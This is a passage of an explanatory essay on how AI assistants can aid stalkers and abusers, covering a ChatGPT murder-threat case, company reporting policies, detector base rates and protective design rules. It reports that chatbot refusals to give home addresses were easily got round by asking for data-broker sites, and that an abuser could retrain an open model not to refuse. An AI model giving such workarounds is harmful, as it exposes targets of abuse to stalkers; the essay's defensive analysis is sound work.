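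The deputies got only Zhou's half of the conversation, without ChatGPT's replies, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). They then went to check that the woman, who was 21, was safe. She had broken up with him by phone because she was afraid to do it in person. Since then he had kept contacting her from numbers generated by different apps, and she had saved screenshots. Detectives found that the anonymous messages matched details unique to Zhou. The visit gave them her side of the story, which OpenAI's reviewers didn't have.

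Officers arrested Zhou in May. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to making written threats to kill or injure, aggravated stalking and unlawful use of a two-way communication device. He faced up to 25 years in prison, but under the plea deal he got eight years of probation, including two with a GPS ankle monitor. He must also attend a batterers' programme, have a mental health evaluation, own no weapons and stay away from her. The judge withheld adjudication, so he has no felony conviction on his record.

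It's unclear whether Zhou would have killed her. 박 (2026) reports in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that he told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but that his lawyer later said he owned no guns. The stalking was real, and it would have justified a police visit even if the plan was a fantasy.

The timing is more worrying. According to 박, Zhou threatened in March to kill her by the end of the month, but the sheriff's office heard about the threat in May. If those dates are right, his deadline had passed weeks before the local police knew about it.

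### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI's policy allows it to report users but doesn't require it to. If a user seems to be planning to harm others, its systems send the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the user. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI may refer the case to the police, according to an August 2025 announcement that Al-Sibai quotes in Futurism.

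OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* adds that the company escalates cases with signs of serious real-world harm for closer investigation. OpenAI discloses most bans, including those for violence, only to the user, but in some sensitive cases it "may contact others who are best positioned to help". That wording could refer to a target, but it could equally refer to the user's parents.

Under a separate policy, OpenAI gives governments data about a user only through valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury (OpenAI, 2026). In February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, the company promised the Canadian government in a letter that it would strengthen its referrals and set up direct contacts with the police. Doe's lawyers quoted the letter and said she was asking for no more than what the company had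 promised.

Tom's wish for a nightly report on Mara is far from an imminent physical threat, so under this policy OpenAI would probably tell nobody about it. That seems right if the assistant has declined to write the report, because then there is no report to warn her about. The policy would apply if he typed that he would be waiting outside her class on Thursday with a knife.

### Ninety true alarms and a thousand false ones

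Serious cases are rare. Dupré's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her* mentions a Pennsylvania man indicted for stalking at least 11 women, and says that Futurism had identified at least ten cases in which a chatbot fed a user's fixation on another person. Even if the true number were a thousand times higher, it would still be a tiny share of chatbot users.

This makes even a very good detector wrong most of the time. Suppose that 100 of a million users are planning serious harm, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. (These figures are invented.) It flags 90 dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged user is dangerous is

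$$\frac{90}{90 + 1{,}000} \approx 8\%$$

By the thresholds in the first table, 8% is high enough for the assistant to decline or to challenge its owner, but far too low for anyone to warn the target or call the police.

Those thresholds assumed that stopping a dangerous owner is worth 100. Stopping a murder is worth far more. If we value it at, say, 10,000, the threshold for reporting drops to 300/10,300, or about 3%, and by this calculation the company should report all 1,090 people. But police who found nothing on eleven of every twelve visits would soon stop responding quickly, so each report would be worth much less than assumed.

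Human review works better. Suppose reviewers read every flagged conversation and report 80 of the 90 real cases and 20 of the 1,000 false ones. Then 80% of the reports are right, which is above even the 75% threshold. But the company now misses 20 of the 100 dangerous users, 10 because the detector didn't flag them and 10 because a reviewer cleared them.

Reviewing 1,090 conversations at ten minutes each would also take about 180 hours. With a billion users and the same rates, it would take 180,000 hours, or a year's work for about 90 people. A small team couldn't do it, and a team under that pressure would presumably make more mistakes.

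Reviewers can err in both directions. If Doe's account of her ex-boyfriend is right, whoever lifted his ban in August 2025 cleared a dangerous man. But one of the two alarming titles on his screen may have been harmless. Volokh guesses that "Fetal suffocation calculation" was about the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates their babies. The complaint supports this guess, since it lists "Fetal Asphyxiation from Maternal Sleep Apnea" among the files he had made with ChatGPT. A reviewer could have settled the question in a minute by opening the conversation, while a detector that scored titles would have got it wrong.

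A report from the target can help more than a better detector, because it comes from outside the conversation. After the flag, the odds that a user is dangerous are 90 to 1,000, or 0.09. Suppose a target is 50 times as likely to complain about a dangerous user as about a harmless one. A complaint then raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, a chance of about 82%. On these numbers, Doe's message in November 2025 should have changed OpenAI's view of her ex more than anything its software had found.

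Tom could send such a message too. He might tell the developer that Mara is stalking him, hoping to get her account suspended or to have a stranger read her chats. The developer should therefore promptly review any account named in a complaint, but base a ban or referral on what the review finds.

### Somewhere to say terrible things

Al-Sibai reports that many users were furious to learn that OpenAI scans conversations and may call the police. Their complaint is reasonable. In the example, software reads a million people's messages to find 100. That may be only weak access, in Register and colleagues' sense, but when reviewers open the flagged conversations, about 1,000 harmless people have a stranger read some of the worst things they have ever typed.

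They may also lose something useful. People say they could kill an ex when they don't mean it, and saying so to a machine hurts nobody. If Tom has to watch his words, he may not mention Mara at all, and then the assistant can't talk him out of harming her. This is Clark's objection to *Tarasoff*, and it defends the interests of targets as well as owners.

Whether he was right depends largely on how many dangerous people would go silent. Suppose that if nobody reports anyone, the assistant talks 20 of the 100 dangerous users out of their plans. If the company does report people, a share $s$ of the 100 go on typing honestly. Staff report 80% of those, half of the reports prevent the harm, and the assistant talks round a fifth of the users who go unreported. The number of people stopped is then

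$$100s \times (0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.2) = 44s$$

This is more than 20 only if $s$ is above about 45%. Nobody knows the real value of $s$. Zhou typed his plans for two months even though OpenAI had announced its policy the summer before. But his is only one case, and the people who kept quiet don't appear in court records.

A company can keep more people talking to its assistant if it reports plans but not feelings. A deputy who read Zhou's messages said they showed repeated rehearsal and planning, not vague emotional venting. "I hate her and I wish she were dead" names a target but contains no plan, so the assistant should respond by asking what happened. Owners also need to know in advance what will be reported. According to Berrien, Zhou thought he was venting in private.

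Companies may not keep to that limit, because they face much more pressure to report too much than too little. *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* (Miller, 2026) describes lawsuits by families who accuse OpenAI of ignoring the Tumbler Ridge gunman's chats. Someone a company wrongly reports may never learn who sent the police, so he is much less likely to sue.

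Careless warnings could do the most harm to women who are already in danger. A woman whose husband beats her may type that she wants to kill him, and a company that warned him could get her killed. Yet Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusion that her husband was abusive, then wrote her a plan for murdering him. If the allegations are true, he needed a warning. A reviewer who has only the wife's messages may not be able to tell whether she is abused or delusional, so the company shouldn't contact the husband in either case. If the threat is specific and imminent, the company should refer it to police or specialists who can speak to her separately and find out whether she is the one who needs protecting.

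## Design rules that protect the target, and what they cost

Calling the police helps only the few targets whose danger somebody has noticed. A developer can do more for the others by changing what its assistant does for every owner, before anyone makes a threat. *Coercive Control Resistant Design* (Burne James, Franklin and colleagues, 2019), a guide written at IBM, warns technologists not to cast themselves as a victim's "saviour". It classes software that automatically reports abuse to the police as controlling, because it takes decisions away from the person in danger. The guide favours giving her ways to manage the risk, such as a setting that notifies her when someone changes her account.

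### The ex as an expected user

Security teams often start with threat modelling. According to *Prevention of Interpersonal HARMS Through Threat Modelling* (Turk and Talas, 2026), the team usually describes the system, lists who might attack it, works out what attackers could do, ranks the threats and designs defences. If the team imagines only outside attackers, a password looks like a good defence.

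But Tom may know Mara's password and may have set up her phone. Hutchings, in *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox*, points out that the attacker in an abusive home is often the account holder, the bill payer and the device's administrator. He doesn't need to break into anything. The features he exploits often have legitimate uses too, so engineers can't find the abuse by scanning for malicious code. Turk and Hutchings (2025), in *Spy-oT*, call this kind of attacker a "Functionality-Enabled" adversary.

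An ex may also have plenty of time. Levy and Schneier mention that Schneier, as a child, opened a four-digit padlock at home by trying the combinations. There are 10,000 of them, which might stop a burglar but not a child with a free day.

Hutchings wants designers to treat abuse as something any user might do in the wrong circumstances. Developers then don't have to work out which owners are like Tom, but everyone else has to accept the same rules.

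IBM's *Design Principles to Combat Domestic Abuse* (2020), by Lesley Nuttall, one of the guide's authors, sets out five principles for designers:

1. **Diversity.** A team with varied experience notices more ways for a product to go wrong. In one of the guide's invented examples, a boy in a refuge sends his father a photo of his homework, and the father finds the refuge from the location stored in the file. The designers hadn't considered that children might use the app.
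2. **Privacy and choice.** People should be able to understand their settings, and the layout shouldn't push them towards the defaults.
3. **Combating gaslighting**, which means making someone doubt her own memory. If a man keeps turning down the heating from his phone, the thermostat should show his partner who changed it, and let her override him.
4. **Security and data.** A product should collect only what it needs, and the members of a household should share control of it.
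5. **Ease of use.** An abuser has less power over a partner who understands the technology as well as he does.

These principles are sensible, but neither IBM document reports testing whether they reduce abuse, and Burne James and colleagues say they aren't specialists in the subject. The principles also mostly protect people who use the product. The partner in the cold room can reach the thermostat, but Mara has no access to Tom's assistant, so rules that protect her have to work even if she does nothing.

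### Testing for abuse before release

Turk, Talas and Hutchings (2025), in *Threat Me Right*, introduced a checklist called HARMS, which a security team can use alongside its technical ones. Here is how a team might apply it to Tom's assistant:

| Type of harm | What the team would ask |
|---|---|
| Harassment | Can it write to Mara every day? |
| Access and infiltration | Can it open her email with a password Tom still has? |
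| Restrictions | Can it cut off her phone if he pays for the plan? |
| Manipulation and tampering | Can it change a calendar they share without leaving a trace? |
| Surveillance | Can it tell him where she is? |

Nuttall's *Mitigating malicious intent with MISUSE threat modelling* starts instead from the abuser's aims: to manipulate, isolate, spy, undermine, scare and embarrass. Undermining someone includes making other people think less of her. A team that looked for this might have anticipated the clinical-looking reports that Jane Doe's ex sent to her clients.

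Turk and Talas use AirTags as an example of what happens without such a review. Reviewers would probably have foreseen the danger of stalking, because surveillance is an obvious risk of a tracking device, but it is harder to predict what people will do with a general tool.

Zhang, Chung and colleagues, in *Abusability of Automation Apps in Intimate Partner Violence*, studied four general-purpose apps that let people automate their phones, for example by silencing the phone whenever its owner arrives at work. They listed what each app could do, then looked for combinations that would let an abuser with access to the phone spy on its owner, impersonate her, flood her with alerts or take control of her settings. They found that the apps' notifications and logs weren't good enough to warn her or help her find the cause.

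They then used a language model to check 12,962 publicly shared automations for Apple's Shortcuts app. They found 1,014, or about 8%, that someone could use to spy on or harass another person. This figure includes ordinary automations that an abuser could repurpose, so it doesn't show how common the abuse is. But two of the researchers volunteer with survivors and had seen such abuse. On one client's phone, an automation closed apps such as Google Maps as soon as she opened them. It had probably started out as a parental control.

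An assistant's scheduled tasks are a lot like these automations, and a developer could check each task before the assistant accepts it. The check would allow "every Friday, list my unpaid bills" but reject "every evening, list where Mara has been."

The rules that such a check could enforce are at different stages:

| Rule | In use? | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time doesn't move an identified person up the album | proposal | no |
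| People can opt out of face grouping | only the album's owner can turn it off | no |
| No secret monitoring, and a visible notice | yes, for apps in Google's store | compared with apps from elsewhere |
| Permission to monitor expires | in a few products | no |
| A request to stop binds the assistant | proposal | only a related safeguard |
| No private home addresses | in some chatbots, inconsistently | informally |

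### Photos: capping the weight on Mara

In the photo album example, Tom looks at most pictures for 3 seconds and at pictures of Mara for 9, so the weight on Mara, $w$, climbs towards 6. Suppose the developer caps the weight on any identified person at 1:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \min\bigl(1,\; w_{\text{old}} + 0.1 \times (\text{actual} - \text{predicted})\bigr)$$

| View of Mara | Predicted without the cap (s) | Predicted with the cap (s) |
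|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 4.14 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 6.68 | 4.00 |
| 20 | 8.19 | 4.00 |
| in the long run | 9.00 | 4.00 |

After the second view, the app predicts 4 seconds however long Tom looks. It is deliberately wrong by 5 seconds every time.

The effect on Tom's mornings depends on how the app uses its predictions. Suppose Mara is in 100 of his 1,000 pictures, and the app chooses pictures in proportion to their predicted viewing time. Without the cap, her share of what he sees is

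$$\frac{100 \times 9}{100 \times 9 + 900 \times 3} = 25\%$$

With the cap, it is $400/3{,}100$, or about 13%. If $w$ were fixed at 0, it would be 10%, the same as her share of the library. So the cap removes about four-fifths of the extra attention. But if the app puts the longest predictions first, the cap has to be 0, because 4 is still more than 3 and Mara would still be at the front of the queue every morning.

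Even a cap of 0 can fail if the app has other weights. Suppose all Mara's pictures are from 2018 and the app also has a weight for the year. The seconds that the app can no longer attribute to Mara will go to 2018 instead, and the prediction will climb back towards 9. A better rule is to train the app only on pictures without identified people in them. Then it learns nothing from how long Tom looks at Mara. (It could still learn from how long he looks at the empty beach where they spent that summer.)

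The rule is a small inconvenience to other owners. A grandmother who lingers over pictures of her grandson won't automatically get more of them, but she can ask for them. Tom can also ask for pictures of Mara, or put together an album of her by hand. Like any input filter, the rule doesn't stop him from looking, which is probably acceptable unless she has asked him to stop using her pictures.

Existing controls instead let owners see less of someone. Apple's *Feature a person, a place, or memory less often in Photos* explains how to feature a person less or never. Google Photos has similar options, which Google admits aren't foolproof, according to PhoneArena's *Google Photos' new update lets you block faces you’d rather avoid*. These controls help if Tom is trying to forget Mara, but Mara can't set them for him.

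### Opting out of face grouping

Mara can't turn off face grouping in Tom's album either. An owner who turns it on asks Google to "make models of the faces that appear in your photos", including other people's faces. Google can also group pictures that don't show someone's face by comparing her clothes with those in pictures taken around the same time, so an opt-out would need to cover that too.

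An opt-out is awkward because the software has to recognise Mara in order to leave her out. She would have to give the company a model of her face, which is what she wants it to stop using. Google already has a system close to the one needed. Users can label their own face "Me", which helps their contacts' apps recognise them and suggest sharing the pictures. An opt-out could use the same label to tell those apps not to group photos of that person.

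It would have to apply only to the albums of people she knows. Suppose the software confuses two strangers' faces once in a million comparisons, and a million people have opted out. If it compared each face in an album with all of them, the chance of at least one false match would be

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

so most people would disappear from their own families' albums. If it compared each face with only 500 contacts who had opted out, the chance would be about 0.05%. But Mara may have removed Tom from her contacts, in which case she would have to name him to the company.

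An innocent owner would lose some convenience. If a man's sister opts out, he has to scroll through the family pictures to find her. Tom can also scroll through his pictures to find Mara, or copy them to an app that ignores her choice. This is still the most useful photo rule for Mara, because it restores some of the effort that used to protect her.

### Monitoring: no secret mode

Since October 2020 Google has required monitoring apps in its store to show the person they monitor a persistent notification and an identifying icon. Google also bans apps that "hide or cloak tracking behavior", according to ITPro's *Google bans ‘stalkerware’ from Play store*. According to Google's *Use of the isMonitoringTool Flag*, the store accepts apps for monitoring other people only if their makers design and market them exclusively for parents or employers. The makers must also declare what the app is for,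 and Google then warns the phone's user that the app is there.

*Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (Maier, Tanczer and Klausner, 2025) compared 20 parental control apps from the app store with 20 popular ones that parents have to download elsewhere.

| | In Google's store | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised its name | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Had visible safeguards, such as reminders or a permanent icon | 17 of 20 | few |
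| Had features useful mainly to parents, such as time limits | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

Twelve of the apps from elsewhere advertised that they could monitor dating apps, which only adults are allowed to use. Eight matched entries in a database of known stalkerware.

The comparison suggests that Google enforces its ban on disguises. It doesn't show that the ban reduces spying, since sellers who want to hide their apps can sell them outside the store, and buyers can get them there. Seventeen of the 20 apps from outside the store came with instructions to turn off Android's malware scanner, which detected 13 of them when the researchers tested it.

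A notice on the target's phone also has limits. Privacy International's *Stalkerware won't disappear with a notification* (2020) objects that an abuser with enough access to the phone to install the app can usually hide the notification too. Even if the target sees it, she may not be able to delete the app safely. Privacy International prefers a warning that comes from the phone's operating system and that nobody can dismiss.

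Tom's assistant may have no software on Mara's phone, so a rule against secret monitoring would have to limit the sources the assistant uses for regular reports. If Mara shares her location, her phone can show her how often the assistant has checked it. Levy and Schneier call this an access trail and give the example of Norway, where anyone can look up another person's salary, but that person can see who looked. If the assistant has to work out her movements from photos and calendars, it has no reliable way to let her know it is doing so, and it shouldn't make regular reports.

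This rule would frustrate some considerate owners. A daughter might want her assistant to check each morning whether her father, who lives alone, has been online. She would have to ask him first, and he might say no. A determined owner could also get around the rule by asking a separate question every evening instead of scheduling a report. To prevent this, the assistant would have to treat repeated questions about the same person as monitoring, and it would sometimes mistake ordinary questions for monitoring, such as those from someone organising a wedding.

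### Permissions that run out

Location sharing usually continues until someone turns it off. Mara may forget that it is on, or be afraid to stop it because Tom would notice. With an expiring permission, sharing stops after a fixed period unless the person whose location is shared renews it.

Suppose Mara leaves Tom on a random day and doesn't think about her phone:

| Permission lasts | Renewals a year | How long Tom can still see her, on average |
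|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 52 | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 12 | 15 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 45 days |
| until she cancels it | 0 | until she remembers |

Burne James and colleagues say that leaving is the most dangerous time for a victim, so even 3.5 days is too long. The developer could also ask people about their permissions when a relationship changes. Levy and Schneier praise Facebook for asking users who report a breakup whether they want to change what their ex can see.

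Expiry also gives Mara an excuse. Turning off sharing can provoke an abuser, but if everybody's permissions run out every month, she can let hers lapse and say she missed the reminder. This works only if Tom's app doesn't show him that she declined to renew.

An abuser can still demand that his partner renew an expiring permission in front of him. *Same violence, different answer* describes an imagined woman who wants a chatbot to write her partner a letter that includes a promise to keep her location on. She would presumably renew the permission too. Expiring permissions therefore help people who have left an abuser more than people who still live with one.

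Monthly renewal means a lot of reminders for everyone else. A couple who share their locations for safety would get 24 a year between them, and one of them might miss one just before a night when sharing mattered. A man with advanced dementia can't renew anything, so someone other than the relative watching him would have to do it. Monthly renewal seems a reasonable default for adults, with an immediate way to stop sharing for anyone who can use it safely.

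### Contact: when Mara says stop

If Mara has blocked Tom or asked him to stop writing, his assistant shouldn't draft, send or schedule anything meant for her, whether by email, from a new account or through a friend. The restriction ends if she writes to him again and says she wants to hear from him.

A block on one service does little by itself, as Darren Zhou showed by contacting his ex from one generated number after another. Burne James and colleagues note that a survivor can remain stressed and afraid if her blocking tools alert her each time a blocked number tries to reach her. A rule on Tom's side reduces the number of attempts.

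A fixed rule also wouldn't depend on how Tom describes the relationship, so saying "she's my wife" would make no difference. Lyu and colleagues compare chatbots' greater leniency towards men who target their partners to how the law long treated violence at home as a private matter.

In the closest test of the idea, *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) compared a purpose-built safeguard with a generic safety prompt on attempts to use AI to manipulate people through their relationships. The safeguard raised the refusal rate by 33.6 percentage points and protective interventions by 39.1. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show whether an assistant would remember Mara's request next month or follow it when Tom switched from email to text messages.

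Some owners have to contact people who don't want to hear from them. A father may need to tell his ex-wife that their son is in hospital, and a landlord may have to serve notice on a tenant who has blocked him. The assistant should help with these messages through a route the other person or a court has accepted, such as a solicitor. In an emergency, the father can phone his ex-wife himself.

The assistant will also misread people. It might take "Stop it, you're killing me" as a refusal, when it is usually a compliment. If the assistant isn't sure, it can ask the owner, but it shouldn't let him explain away a plain refusal.

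Tom can evade the rule by deleting Mara's email before he connects his account, or by using another company's assistant. Companies could share a list of refusals, but the list would reveal who is afraid of whom, and a leak could be disastrous. Each company should probably apply the rule only within its own service and accept that Tom can still write the emails himself.

### Home addresses

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US group, has published a proposal on addresses called *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026). Sherman asks AI companies to stop their chatbots from contributing to doxxing, the exposure of someone's private details. Sherman is mainly worried about data brokers, companies that collect public records, link them to named people and sell the results, often for a few dollars.

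Futurism gave Grok the names of 33 people who weren't public figures. Grok returned correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of them and current work addresses for four others. Some of the home addresses clearly came from a data broker.

When Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address", all four refused. He then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he could look. Gemini named several people-search sites. ChatGPT described the types of places where addresses appear and listed ten data brokers when he asked for them. He was using models from the winter of 2025–26 and didn't name a real person, so the test shows only that a refusal can be easy to get around.

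The rule has to cover ways of finding an address as well as the address itself. An assistant shouldn't look up where a private person lives, work it out from pictures, get it from a photo's location data, or recommend a site that sells it. It can still read out an address that the person gave its owner, unless that person has since asked the owner to stay away.

For a wedding invitation, this rule delays the owner by a few minutes, since the assistant can help write a message asking the guest for her address. A creditor may need to go through a court or a lawyer. The burden is greater for someone who has no other way to reach the person.

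Tom can still look for Mara's address with a search engine or pay a data broker for it, as Sherman accepts. An assistant that refuses to help only slows him down. Removing addresses from brokers' sites would protect Mara better because it would work whichever tool Tom used. But Sherman doubts that AI companies will support limits on collecting public records, since their businesses depend on collecting web data.

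### Assistants that nobody else controls

All of these rules depend on a company running the assistant. Tom could download an open model and run it on his own computer. He could remove its instructions, retrain it not to refuse, and give it his photo library. No company would see what he asked or be able to suspend his account.

The apps in Maier and colleagues' study are the nearest comparison. Most sellers disguised their software once they were outside the store's control. With a private assistant, Tom wouldn't even need a seller, because he could change it himself or ask another AI to help.

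Rules that apply on Mara's side would still work. If her permission expires, her phone stops sharing her location, whatever software Tom uses. Her email provider can block his messages whether he or a machine wrote them, although he can open new accounts. If data brokers no longer sell her address, his assistant can't buy it. The photo rules protect her least, because he already has the pictures and can process them at home. The law still applies to what he does with the results.

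Rules for company-run assistants still have some use. Hutchings wants secret monitoring to be hard instead of seamless, and many people who would accept a nightly report from an app they already use wouldn't spend a weekend building one. Private assistants also have advantages for targets. If Mara runs her own, no developer holds her notes about Tom, though she has to keep him away from the computer.

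### Grieving relatives and lost family

Fixed rules treat a widower the same way they treat Tom. A man who looks at each picture of his late wife for 9 seconds may want the album to show him more of them, and she can't give permission, but he may also want fewer. Gizmodo's *How to hide someone in your Google Photos memories* (2023) recommends that people mourning "a romantic breakup or a deceased dog" hide faces. How long he looks doesn't show which he wants, so the cap does him little harm as long as the album lets him choose. If his wife had opted out of face grouping before she died, the developer would have to decide whether her choice still applies. A reasonable compromise is to let him search for her by name but keep the results private to him.

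The address rule is harder on people searching for lost relatives. A woman adopted as a baby may want to find her birth mother, and a man may want to find the brother he lost touch with in childhood. Neither can ask the relative for an address. But a father looking for the daughter who ran away from him might tell the same story as that man, and just as sincerely.

Adoption contact registers and family tracing services offer a way round this. An intermediary finds the relative, says who is looking, and passes on contact details only if the relative agrees. An assistant could help the woman fill in the forms, collect old records and write a letter for the intermediary to deliver. It would not give her the address until her mother agreed to share it.

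This would make her wait, and she might never find her mother. The intermediary might take months over a search that an assistant could finish in a minute, and her mother could be ill. An exception for urgent cases would help her, but the father could use it too by claiming to be dying. The intermediary can put urgent searches first without giving either of them the address.
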